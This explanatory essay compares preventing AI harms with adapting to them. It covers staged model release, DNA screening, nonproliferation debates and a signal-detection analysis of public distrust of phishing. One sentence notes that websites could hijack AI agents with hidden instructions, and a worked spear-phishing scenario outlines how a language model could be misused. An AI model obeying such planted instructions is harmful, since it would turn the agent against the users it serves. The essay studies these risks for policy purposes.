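# Adapting to AI harms or preventing them: what spam, phishing, faked photographs and lasting harms show

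## What it means to prevent a harm or adapt to it

A society can respond to a dangerous new technology by limiting what people build or who can obtain it, or by letting it spread and trying to reduce the damage. Governments restricted nuclear material, but they let cars spread and dealt with the crashes through seatbelts, speed limits and ambulances. The choice is still open for many uses of artificial intelligence, and it is hard because a model that helps programmers find faults in software can also help a thief find them.

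People who would rather let AI spread often argue that the public grew suspicious of older technologies of deception, such as spam, phishing and faked photographs, and that the harm faded. Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk. Phishing uses deceptive emails, messages or websites to trick people into giving up sensitive data such as passwords. Forgers altered photographs long before computers existed, and the modern counterpart is the deepfake, AI-generated sound or imagery that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did. Testing this argument requires more exact terms than people usually use in the debate.

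Prevention means changing which AI capabilities developers build, release or make available, so that the harmful use cannot occur. Adaptation means reducing the harm a capability does while taking its existence and spread as given. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws roughly this distinction but calls prevention "capability-modifying interventions". It counts a measure as adaptation only if the measure would still reduce harm with every AI model exactly as capable, and exactly as easy to get, as before.

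### From a new capability to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to a harm into five stages. In development, someone builds a system with a given capability. In diffusion, the capability spreads from its first developers to other users. In use, someone applies the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. (A system outside human control may have no user.) Initial harm is the first damaging event, and impact is the further damage that follows from it.

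Diffusion can happen when a developer sells access over the internet while keeping the model on its own machines, or when it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It can also happen when other developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that.

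The running example, with a few details added here, is a spear-phishing email, which is a phishing message aimed at a particular person or organisation. A company trains a general-purpose language model that writes fluent, persuasive text in any style (development) and puts it on sale (diffusion). A criminal uses the model to write to several hundred engineers at an arms manufacturer, mentioning each recipient's own projects and colleagues (use). One engineer types a password into a false login page, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files (initial harm). The criminal sells the designs to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die in a later conflict as a result (impact).

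Prevention acts on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on use, initial harm and impact, and Bernardi and colleagues have a name for the intervention at each point. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence accepts that the attempt will happen and lowers its chance of success. Remedy accepts that the attempt has succeeded and limits what follows. They suggest measures of every kind against the email:

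| Link | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train the model to refuse harmful requests, or make its output easier to recognise as AI-generated | Prevention |
| Diffusion | Offer the model only through the developer's own servers, and cut off customers who break the terms | Prevention |
| Use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; create a credible threat of punishment | Adaptation by avoidance |
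| Initial harm | Train staff to spot phishing; flag suspect messages; require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files | Adaptation by defence |
| Impact | Keep false documents among the real ones; make it less attractive for staff with practical know-how to work for the foreign state | Adaptation by remedy |

The remedies rely on stolen designs being worth little to a buyer who cannot tell the real ones from decoys, or who lacks people with the unwritten knowledge to build from them. For ordinary financial scams, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, proposes visible law enforcement as avoidance, better spam filters and public awareness as defence, and insurance or compensation for victims as remedy.

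A good enough remedy can cancel the impact of an initial harm. Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as an event that would "by default" leave someone worse off, so a later response can still change the outcome. If a worker loses a job to AI and receives compensation larger than the lost wages, the initial harm has occurred, but the worker is no worse off financially. They also concede that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which an analyst could validly sort into the five links in different ways.

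Public suspicion has a small place in this scheme because an employee's hesitation before clicking is only one defence, alongside the filter, the warning banner and the approval rule. In casual talk, people confuse two forms of suspicion. Learned distrust is a general drop in people's willingness to believe a kind of message or image once they know it can be faked. Discernment is the ability to tell the genuine from the false. An employee with learned distrust may ignore half of all outside email, including genuine messages, whereas discernment would let them ignore only the fraudulent messages and still answer customers.

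A harm can fade without people becoming more suspicious. Reported losses from a scam can fall because police arrested the gang, filters stopped the messages, banks changed how they move money, or recipients became more suspicious. The total would look the same in each case. Crediting suspicion would require evidence that people who received the messages fell for them less often than before, and that the messages had not become less convincing.

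### Who adapts, and when

Spontaneous adaptation is adjustment that people and firms make unprompted, such as growing wary of strange emails. Planned adaptation is adjustment that someone organises and pays for, such as filters, screening, software patches or victim support. Planned adaptation can easily be mistaken for spontaneous, as it could be in road safety by someone who saw only falling deaths and careful pedestrians. Bernardi and colleagues point to the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom, and credit the fall in deaths partly to speed limits and safety campaigns as well as to more careful walkers. For road deaths in general, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* dates the start of the decline to around 1970, when the number of vehicles was still growing, and lists seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving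 among the causes.

Adaptation can also be reactive, responding to harm as it appears, or proactive, anticipating it. Societies reacted to smoking discouragingly slowly, taking decades to act after the damage was widely understood. As an example of proactive adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues cite the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Planned adaptation can still be reactive, as when a bank redesigns its payment checks after a wave of fraud. Proactive adaptation can happen without anyone organising it, as when a family agrees on a password after reading about cloned voices. But the suspicion people learn from experience is necessarily reactive, because somebody has to be fooled first.

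Much of this vocabulary comes from climate policy. The IPCC (2024), the United Nations panel on climate science, describes spontaneous adaptation as a response to climate effects that people have already experienced, without any plan that deals explicitly with climate change. The larger distinction carries over as well. Governments can cut emissions, which tackles warming at its source, or they can build sea walls and change crops to limit the damage from the warming that happens anyway. Nobody regards these as rivals in principle, and by an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. (Climate specialists call emission cuts "mitigation", a word that elsewhere in risk policy often means softening a harm already under way.)

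The parallel with climate change is weaker when prevention is only partial. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere reduces warming slightly. But if nine developers withhold a dangerous capability and a tenth publishes it in an open-weight model, everyone with suitable hardware can use it. The nine have delayed its spread but may have achieved little else.

### Cases near the boundary

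Laws against misuse are adaptation under the definitions above, even though most people would say that a law against fraud prevents fraud. Such a law leaves the AI model as capable and as available as it was, whereas a law that forbids a company to release the model is prevention. Someone who prefers adaptation may therefore still want many laws. Bernardi and colleagues classify criminal law as avoidance, although courts punish fraudsters after the damage, because the prospect of punishment has its effect earlier, when a would-be fraudster is deciding whether to go ahead.

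The screening of DNA orders is also hard to classify as prevention or adaptation. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, and someone who has designed a pathogen on a computer still needs the physical material to produce it. A company that screens orders checks them for dangerous sequences, and may check who the customer is, before it supplies anything. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) calls mandatory screening a very effective way to "prevent illicit access to biological agents". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists screening among measures for building resilience, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats it as a layer of protection outside the AI model. These descriptions are compatible, because screening is a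 way to prevent the weapon and also a way to adapt to the model that helped design it. Whether one calls it prevention or adaptation depends on whether one regards the weapon or the model as the source of the danger.

Even one group of researchers has drawn the line between prevention and adaptation in different places. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses a shorter chain of three stages, in which society can modify capabilities, mitigate harm or respond afterwards. It places controls on chemical precursors and on authentic-looking social media accounts at the capabilities stage, alongside restrictions on AI models themselves. A year later, Anderljung was senior author of the paper with Bernardi, which classes limits on an attacker's other resources, which would include precursors, as avoidance, and so as adaptation. The later placement has a practical advantage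 because it separates the measures that need AI developers to cooperate from those that work whatever developers do.

"Society will adapt" can also be a more demanding claim than it sounds. With biological weapons, adapting may require compulsory checks that governments in many countries still have to legislate for, fund and enforce, and public wariness could not replace those checks.

Staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model, is a form of prevention because it acts on diffusion, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it also gives society more time to adapt. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find exploitable flaws in software, to a small group of organisations and withheld it from the public. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about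 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Repairs went more slowly. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source projects, 75 had patches, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The gap was partly due to how recent the reports were, but Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

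On 9 June, less than three months after the first announcement, the company put a model of the same class on general sale (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, passes risky requests on cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Vetted defenders received the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Prevention was now partial, with access varying by user, and the period of tighter restriction was over. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which saves lives only if somebody produces and distributes a vaccine before it ends.

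Open-weight models limit how long a developer can stretch out the stages. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced systems, depending on the capability. A company that withholds a capability can therefore expect to gain only months for defenders, unless open-weight developers withhold it too.

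### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt, absorb shocks and recover. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as the ability to keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "adapt" more narrowly. It divides resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting, where adapting means making lasting changes so that the next shock does less damage.

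Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried to make the idea measurable by separating a country's vulnerability from its short-term capacity to cope and its longer-term capacity to adapt. For cyberattacks, vulnerability might be measured by how far the country relies on digital services, capacity to cope by how quickly organisations install patches, and capacity to adapt by how many security specialists are in training. A trial on Australia found gaps, for instance in medical stockpiles, but the researchers could not say whether the country's resilience was good enough, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries.

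That difficulty affects prevention too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the acceptable risk of publishing a model depend on how much harm the receiving society can absorb, so the same model may be tolerable in one place or year but not in another. A decision about prevention therefore depends on a forecast of how well society can adapt. Because a published model crosses borders freely, that forecast has to hold for countries with weak hospitals and old software as well as for the developer's own country.

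Such forecasts rest on little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI, and its own examples draw on older, non-AI risks. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent even if a route to harm is open only briefly. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1980s that societies often do better to cope with dangers as they appear than to try to anticipate them all. Whether that advice suits AI depends on the conditions under which adaptation works, which the older cases can help to identify.

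## The argument for adapting first and the conditions it needs

The general argument for letting a technology spread has four premises. People cannot reliably predict which dangers it will bring. Restricting it gives up benefits, some of which would have made people safer. Restrictions burden many people who would never have used the technology to do harm. And societies have usually recovered from the harms of earlier technologies. The conclusion is that adaptation should be the default, and anyone who wants prevention should have to justify it case by case. The best-known advocates all allow exceptions, so the dispute is mostly about how broad the exceptions should be and how much evidence they should require.

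### The premises and the objections to them

Chatbots have already had effects that few people predicted. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, most observers foresaw neither the popularity of AI companions nor "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that a flattering chatbot seems to encourage, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. Rules based on those forecasts would have targeted the wrong danger. But some forecasts are much better than others. The research agencies that paid to harden infrastructure before AI bug-finding tools had spread were right to expect those tools. Poor foresight is also a reason to doubt any confident forecast that society will cope.

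Those same tools show the claim about lost benefits most clearly. A program that finds flaws in software can protect the people who run the software, so a ban would leave them more exposed. How much they gain depends on who gets the program and when, since a general release also equips thieves. The claim is weaker against a selective restriction than against a ban. Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave defenders the model first.

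If a government forbids publishing an open-weight model because a few users might abuse it, researchers and small companies lose the model too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that governments will have to act to some extent, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he concedes that government action can destroy economic value, coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right, and even worsen the problem. But leaving a technology unrestricted also has innocent victims. A pensioner who loses savings to a caller with a cloned voice had no say in the release of the software. Anyone who relies on this premise has to compare two burdens that usually fall on different people.

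Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarizes the premise about recovery fairly before questioning it. American meatpacking and coal mining were dangerously chaotic for years until regulation caught up. Locks and lockpicks, or computer viruses and antivirus software, competed until they reached a new balance, and the world survived. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that these precedents may not carry over. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and will then become capable enough to make calculations based on older technologies irrelevant. Even without that prediction, the meatpacking and mining examples count against the hope that people will adjust unprompted, because regulation restored order.

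### Wildavsky's condition

Wildavsky gave the argument its most developed form in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means trying to predict and prevent harms, with resilience, by which he meant learning from harm and recovering in better shape. Anticipation tends to need a central authority that regulates each trial of something new, while resilience depends on many people trying things quickly and correcting their mistakes.

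What Wildavsky called anticipation includes some forms of adaptation as well as prevention. Compulsory screening of DNA orders is adaptation because it requires no change to AI models, but he would also have called it anticipation because it acts on a predicted harm before anyone has suffered it. His doubts about anticipation therefore apply to much of what people now propose as planned adaptation.

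Wildavsky called the extreme form of anticipation "trial without error". Under that rule, nobody may introduce a technology until they know it will do no harm. Hardly anyone could meet this requirement, because people learn much of what a technology does by using it. Older dangers that the technology might have reduced would therefore continue. Wildavsky wanted governments to judge a technology by its net benefit instead.

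He based this case on three principles: nobody can be certain of the effects of a change, the same objects and acts bring both safety and harm, and a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. He called the last principle the "rule of sacrifice" and used it, among other things, to warn against rescuing large firms from failure.

Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a mistaken precaution can itself do harm. *Risk and Safety*, a later encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, specifies that planners must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to remedy it without making things worse. To be resilient, a society needs wealth, knowledge, communications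 and working organisations that it can turn to problems nobody foresaw.

By this test, screening DNA orders for the sequences of known pathogens looks like a good case for anticipation, because the danger and the remedy are fairly well understood. Emotional dependence on chatbots, when it first appeared, was a better case for resilience. The test is less comfortable to apply when experts can describe a danger but cannot estimate its probability, the remedy is uncertain, and the first occurrence might do enormous harm, because a literal reading then favors waiting and learning.

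Wildavsky's other remarks suggest that he assumed more than the test states. He wrote that people must sample the unknown "in small doses" to stay practised at coping. He also said that spreading risk among many parts works only while each part fails independently of its backups. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society in a precarious position would need to anticipate difficulties from which it could not recover. His preference for resilience is therefore most convincing where errors are small, separate and survivable. People still have to predict whether a new AI system's errors will be like that.

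In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) accepted that long-term safety requires some risk-taking but thought that Wildavsky had chosen his examples carefully. In biotechnology, for example, knowledge had already spread so far that governments could do little except respond to problems, which made resilience look better than it might have earlier.

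Short also disputed an inference central to the book. Wildavsky reasoned that because society grows safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many of the "new" hazards had been there all along, and that people discovered them through scientific study and closer monitoring. Those discoveries were a large part of why health improved, Short argued, and might not have happened without governments more active than Wildavsky wanted. If Short was right, some of the safety that Wildavsky credited to trial and error came from institutions whose job was to look for hazards.

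Short also objected, on grounds of fairness, that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across the whole of society and paid little attention to who received which. He doubted that vague future benefits would reassure people whose lives suffer from the errors of others. The two also disagreed about personal injury law, which governs who pays for such harm. Wildavsky admired its older form, in which courts made people pay for harm only when they were at fault, and complained that stricter liability had turned the courts into regulators. Short answered that the older law had allowed a good deal of callousness in the nineteenth century, and that injury law had not reliably deterred or compensated injuries that take years to appear.

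Trial and error also requires somebody to act on the lesson. Short took an example from the sociologist Lee Clarke's study of a 1981 accident in Binghamton, New York. An electrical fault started a fire in a state office building and released toxic coolant from a transformer. The fire code required builders to seal ventilation shafts near a mechanical room, which would have confined the chemicals to that room, but the state had exempted itself from its own code. Toxic soot spread through the building and into the streets. Both the danger and the remedy were known, so Wildavsky's condition for anticipation was arguably met, but the precaution still failed because of the state's exemption.

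### From hammers to uranium

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) applied Wildavsky's ideas to the internet and arranged possible responses to a risky technology along a scale. Prohibition suppresses the technology or bans products that use it. Anticipatory regulation controls how people use the technology without banning it, for example through licences or restrictive defaults. Resiliency relies on education, labelling, transparency and tools that let people protect themselves. Adaptation, in his narrow sense, means learning to live with a risk through experience, trial and error, and changing social norms.

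Thierer's example of adaptation was the hammer. Hammers smash fingers and occasionally kill people, yet governments do not license them or require a course in using them. His example at the other extreme was uranium, which most private citizens may not own because the possible destruction is unbearable. He thought that most real disputes lie between anticipatory regulation and resiliency. For information technology, he wanted a presumption in favour of resiliency and adaptation, which evidence of clear harm or market failure could overturn in a particular case.

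This scale does not line up with the distinction between prevention and adaptation. Thierer's "adaptation" is close to spontaneous adaptation. His "resiliency" includes some planned measures, such as teaching children to think before they click, but he did not want authorities to impose them. Compulsory DNA screening would count as anticipatory regulation on his scale, so an advocate who wants AI models to spread freely while governments impose strict screening on laboratories is asking for more regulation than Thierer's default.

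Thierer's best example is Gmail, which Google launched in 2004. It offered a gigabyte of storage when the leading rival offered less than 10 megabytes, and Google paid for it by showing advertisements that matched keywords in users' emails. Some privacy groups said Google would be reading people's mail and campaigned to ban the practice. Policymakers did not act, the alarm died down, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people used the service. Thierer concluded that people had adapted their expectations of privacy.

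The case supports his claim that early restrictions can deprive the public of something it turns out to want. It is weaker evidence that a harm faded, because popularity alone doesn't show whether users learned that the fear was exaggerated, decided that free storage was worth some loss of privacy, or simply stopped thinking about it.

Thierer also made an argument about the burden of proof. An inventor can never prove the absence of all harm, while a critic can always imagine some. That is a good reason not to demand proof of safety. But if a technology is presumed acceptable until there is clear evidence of harm, someone may have to be hurt first, since the clearest evidence is usually an injury. This drawback is small for a playground climbing frame, another of his examples, because a child who falls from one learns from the fall and usually recovers. He cites studies in which children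 who had been hurt in a fall before the age of nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers. A victim of fraud or a cyberattack may learn little that helps anyone else, and may not be the person who took the risk.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed version of this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI's economic effects to be slow because companies have to build products, redesign work and satisfy regulators before a new capability changes much.

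On deliberate misuse, they argue that a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's. If developers make it refuse all such requests, they block honest uses, and if they do not, criminals can assemble an attack from requests that each look harmless. The main defences must therefore lie outside the model, in filters, secure browsers and controls on dangerous materials.

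Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the general strategy. They build on Marchant and Stevens, who distinguished four ways of governing new technologies: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor broaden resilience to also include steps taken before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known threats. This differs greatly from Wildavsky's trial and error, because governments must predict at least roughly where attacks will come. The unpredictability of harms therefore gives less support to this version of resilience.

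They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands indefinitely, because the knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think the policy would leave society exposed if it failed, for instance because somebody leaked a model's parameters. It would also leave fewer companies supplying everyone's AI, they argue, so one flaw could affect thousands of applications at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is Wildavsky's point about independent failures, applied to AI suppliers.

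Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals carry a risk if they are wrong about AI. Better early warning would help whether or not they are right. Wide access to open models would help if AI remains an ordinary tool, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, though that might come too late for open models already published.

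### The dispute over extraordinary measures

Derek Thompson, a journalist, admired the 2025 essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He described the opposing view that AI will learn to build better versions of itself, and contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into weapons or viruses. Thompson reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI learning to improve itself in this way by 2028 at 60 percent.

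Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarise the rest of Thompson's argument. He agrees with them that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, but he thinks that its capabilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee, with cyberattacks and biological weapons as his main examples. In his view, this makes AI abnormal and justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may sell. Thompson and Wildavsky both start from the premise that the dangers are unpredictable, but they reach opposite conclusions. Either conclusion can be reasonable, because unpredictability is a reason to experiment when the worst surprise is small and a reason for caution when it might be catastrophic.

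Because Thompson left "extraordinary" undefined, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people because of expected harms rather than harms that have happened, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the ordinary process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as fairly low on this scale, and export controls on chips as modest.

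They offer two American precedents for restraint. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information online. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions. The government also tried to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for official access and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

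The encryption case is good evidence that governments can underestimate the harm a restriction would do, and the T-shirts show how hard it is to contain something that people can copy. But encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, so the precedent applies well to AI capabilities that favour defenders and poorly to those that favour attackers. It also leaves unknown how many crimes encryption helped to conceal. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a case on the other side, in which terrorist attacks with dynamite led Americans to accept a lasting growth in government surveillance.

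Their reply separates two claims that readers of the 2025 essay could easily confuse. The prediction of slow labour-market change depends on how long organisations take to adopt AI. The claim about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker does not have to wait for a company to reorganise. They accept that AI might upset this balance for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would then be at real risk. They also think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage from early internet attacks, when teenagers brought down major websites. But they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so they regard resilience as the urgent priority. They admit that American governments have been poor at paying for it.

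By November their emphasis had shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central, and they grant that slowing change can gain valuable time. As in 2025, their case does not depend on AI itself progressing slowly. It does depend on defenders improving faster than attackers, which is harder because defenders such as hospitals and power companies are organisations, and organisations change slowly.

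The blog essay *Always Account for Adaptation* says more directly that adaptation could fail if a capability is secret, concentrated in a few hands and very sudden. These conditions usefully add to Wildavsky's, because people cannot learn from an attack they have not noticed. The writer recalls that in the early weeks of Covid, people who saw the pandemic coming expected everyone else to carry on as before, but most societies reacted strongly, if late and clumsily. The writer expects a similar response to AI, with much of the damage taking the form of precautions and lost convenience. If websites can hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, for example, people will let their agents visit only approved sites. The Covid comparison is less reassuring than it appears. Governments closed businesses and paid for vaccines, so much of the response was planned and some of it compulsory, and the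 disease still killed millions of people.

### Which capabilities to restrict

The leading proposal for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They would restrict only some dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm on a large scale. They consider it debatable whether to limit technologies that favour attackers but do only local damage.

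They place biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt service or because the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. A web browser that receives frequent updates is much easier to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a warning about what small groups can do. Despite limited expertise, the cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

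Their proposal has three parts:

- Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, inspect the buyers and require notice of resale. Chips could also report their location and disable themselves if somebody smuggled them.
- Developers would protect the parameters of their most capable models against theft by outsiders and by their own staff.
- Companies would build in safeguards against misuse and check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous capabilities.

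The chip controls rest on an analogy with uranium that Kapoor and Narayanan reject. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips are physical objects, hard to manufacture and closely tied to how capable a model becomes. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, since the techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. Scarce chips can stop a terrorist group from training a leading model, but they give little protection once another developer has published a comparable one, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Nonproliferation would therefore also have to cover open-weight releases, including those from other countries. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that to require licences for models and steadily growing government control, and they ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop.

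The two camps agree on more than one would expect from their slogans. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on bug-finding AI as long as it favours defenders, which they believe it does now. Hendrycks and colleagues would let it spread on the same condition, but they doubt that it favours defenders of infrastructure. On biology, both camps want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they disagree about whether screening and similar measures are enough without limits on the AI models. That depends on how complete the measures are and how much harm a single failure could do.

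### How to read the record of recovery

This argument depends heavily on the premise about recovery, which is the main reason to expect that societies will manage harms they did not foresee. Wildavsky and Wildavsky support the premise with falling American death rates, which they link to wealth and decentralised experiment. Over the twentieth century, deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88 percent, from 184 per 100,000 people a year to 22, and the rate of fatal accidents roughly halved. But totals like these combine thousands of hazards, so a country can become safer on average while the harm from one technology continues or grows. The totals also don't show how much of the improvement came from markets and how much from sewers, vaccines and inspectors.

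Case histories can be more exact, but people tend to choose the ones that make their conclusions look natural. Thierer recalls the panics over comic books and video games, and others cite Photoshop. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The record is also incomplete where prevention succeeded, since nobody can observe how well societies would have adapted to, for example, the free sale of uranium.

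People also remember harms that faded as problems society solved, but they may stop thinking of a continuing harm as the result of a technology. To estimate how often societies recover, researchers would have to choose cases before looking at how they ended, and include harms that continued after everyone knew about them. They would also have to check whether the damage fell or people merely stopped objecting to it.

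## What public distrust can do and what it costs

People lose less to fraud when they get better at telling real from fake (discernment), and also when they come to believe less of everything (learned distrust), so falling losses do not show which has happened. But learned distrust also leads people to reject honest callers, true news and authentic recordings, and hardly anyone measures that harm.

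### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework from the psychology of perception, keeps discernment and learned distrust apart. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to news and sorts people's judgements into four outcomes. Accepting something true is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting something false is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. (The names suit a listener straining to hear a faint tone, so a "false alarm" here means that somebody believed a fake.)

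In a simple model, a reader scores every message by how genuine it looks. The scores of genuine and fraudulent messages form two bell curves. Genuine messages tend to score higher, but the curves overlap because a hurried note from a real colleague may score low and a polished fake may score high. The reader sets a threshold and accepts every message that scores above it.

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. It depends on how different the two kinds of message look to the reader. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In these terms, discernment is sensitivity, and learned distrust is a rise in the threshold.

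Researchers can calculate both from two percentages: H, the share of genuine messages that people accept, and F, the share of fraudulent ones that they accept. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, who study how people judge news, give the standard formulas in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(95%) is about 1.64. Sensitivity is d′, and the threshold is c, which is zero when people make both kinds of error at the same rate, negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

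Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 20 are fraudulent. People accept 95% of the genuine messages and 50% of the fraudulent ones, so they accept 10 fraudulent messages and reject 49 genuine ones. Their sensitivity is 1.64 − 0 = 1.64.

After some alarming publicity, they raise their threshold until they accept only 80% of the genuine messages. They have learned nothing about what a fraud looks like, so d′ is still 1.64. z(F) is therefore 0.84 − 1.64 = −0.80, which means they accept 21% of the frauds. They now fall for about 4 frauds instead of 10, but they reject 196 genuine messages instead of 49. They lose 147 more genuine messages to avoid about 6 frauds, or about 25 for each fraud avoided.

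| Situation | Frauds sent | Frauds accepted | Genuine messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 49 |
| Higher threshold, same sensitivity | 20 | about 4 | 196 |
| Higher threshold, and the attacker sends 2.4 times as many | 48 | about 10 | 196 |
| Better sensitivity, and people still accept 95% of genuine messages | 20 | about 4 | 49 |

As the last row shows, if people's discernment (d′) had risen to about 2.45, they would have avoided the same 6 frauds without rejecting any more genuine messages than before.

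Whether it is worth losing 25 genuine messages to avoid one fraud depends on what is at stake. A company's accountant should question 25 honest requests to change a supplier's bank details if that stops one false request. A shop that ignores 25 customers to avoid one nuisance email will lose business. People also lose more genuine messages per fraud avoided as they grow more suspicious. In this example, the first small increase in the threshold loses about 13 genuine messages for each fraud avoided, and the last loses about 47. Much of this loss is due to frauds being rare here. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were fraudulent, the same overall shift would lose about 2 genuine messages per fraud avoided instead of 25.

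An attacker can undo the gain by sending 48 frauds instead of 20. About 10 then succeed again, and the public still misses the 147 genuine messages. An attacker could also write more convincing frauds, which would bring the two curves closer together. A door-to-door swindler cannot easily visit 2.4 times as many houses, but a criminal with a language model can send 2.4 times as many emails for very little money. Learned distrust therefore protects people best when each attempt takes the attacker substantial time or money.

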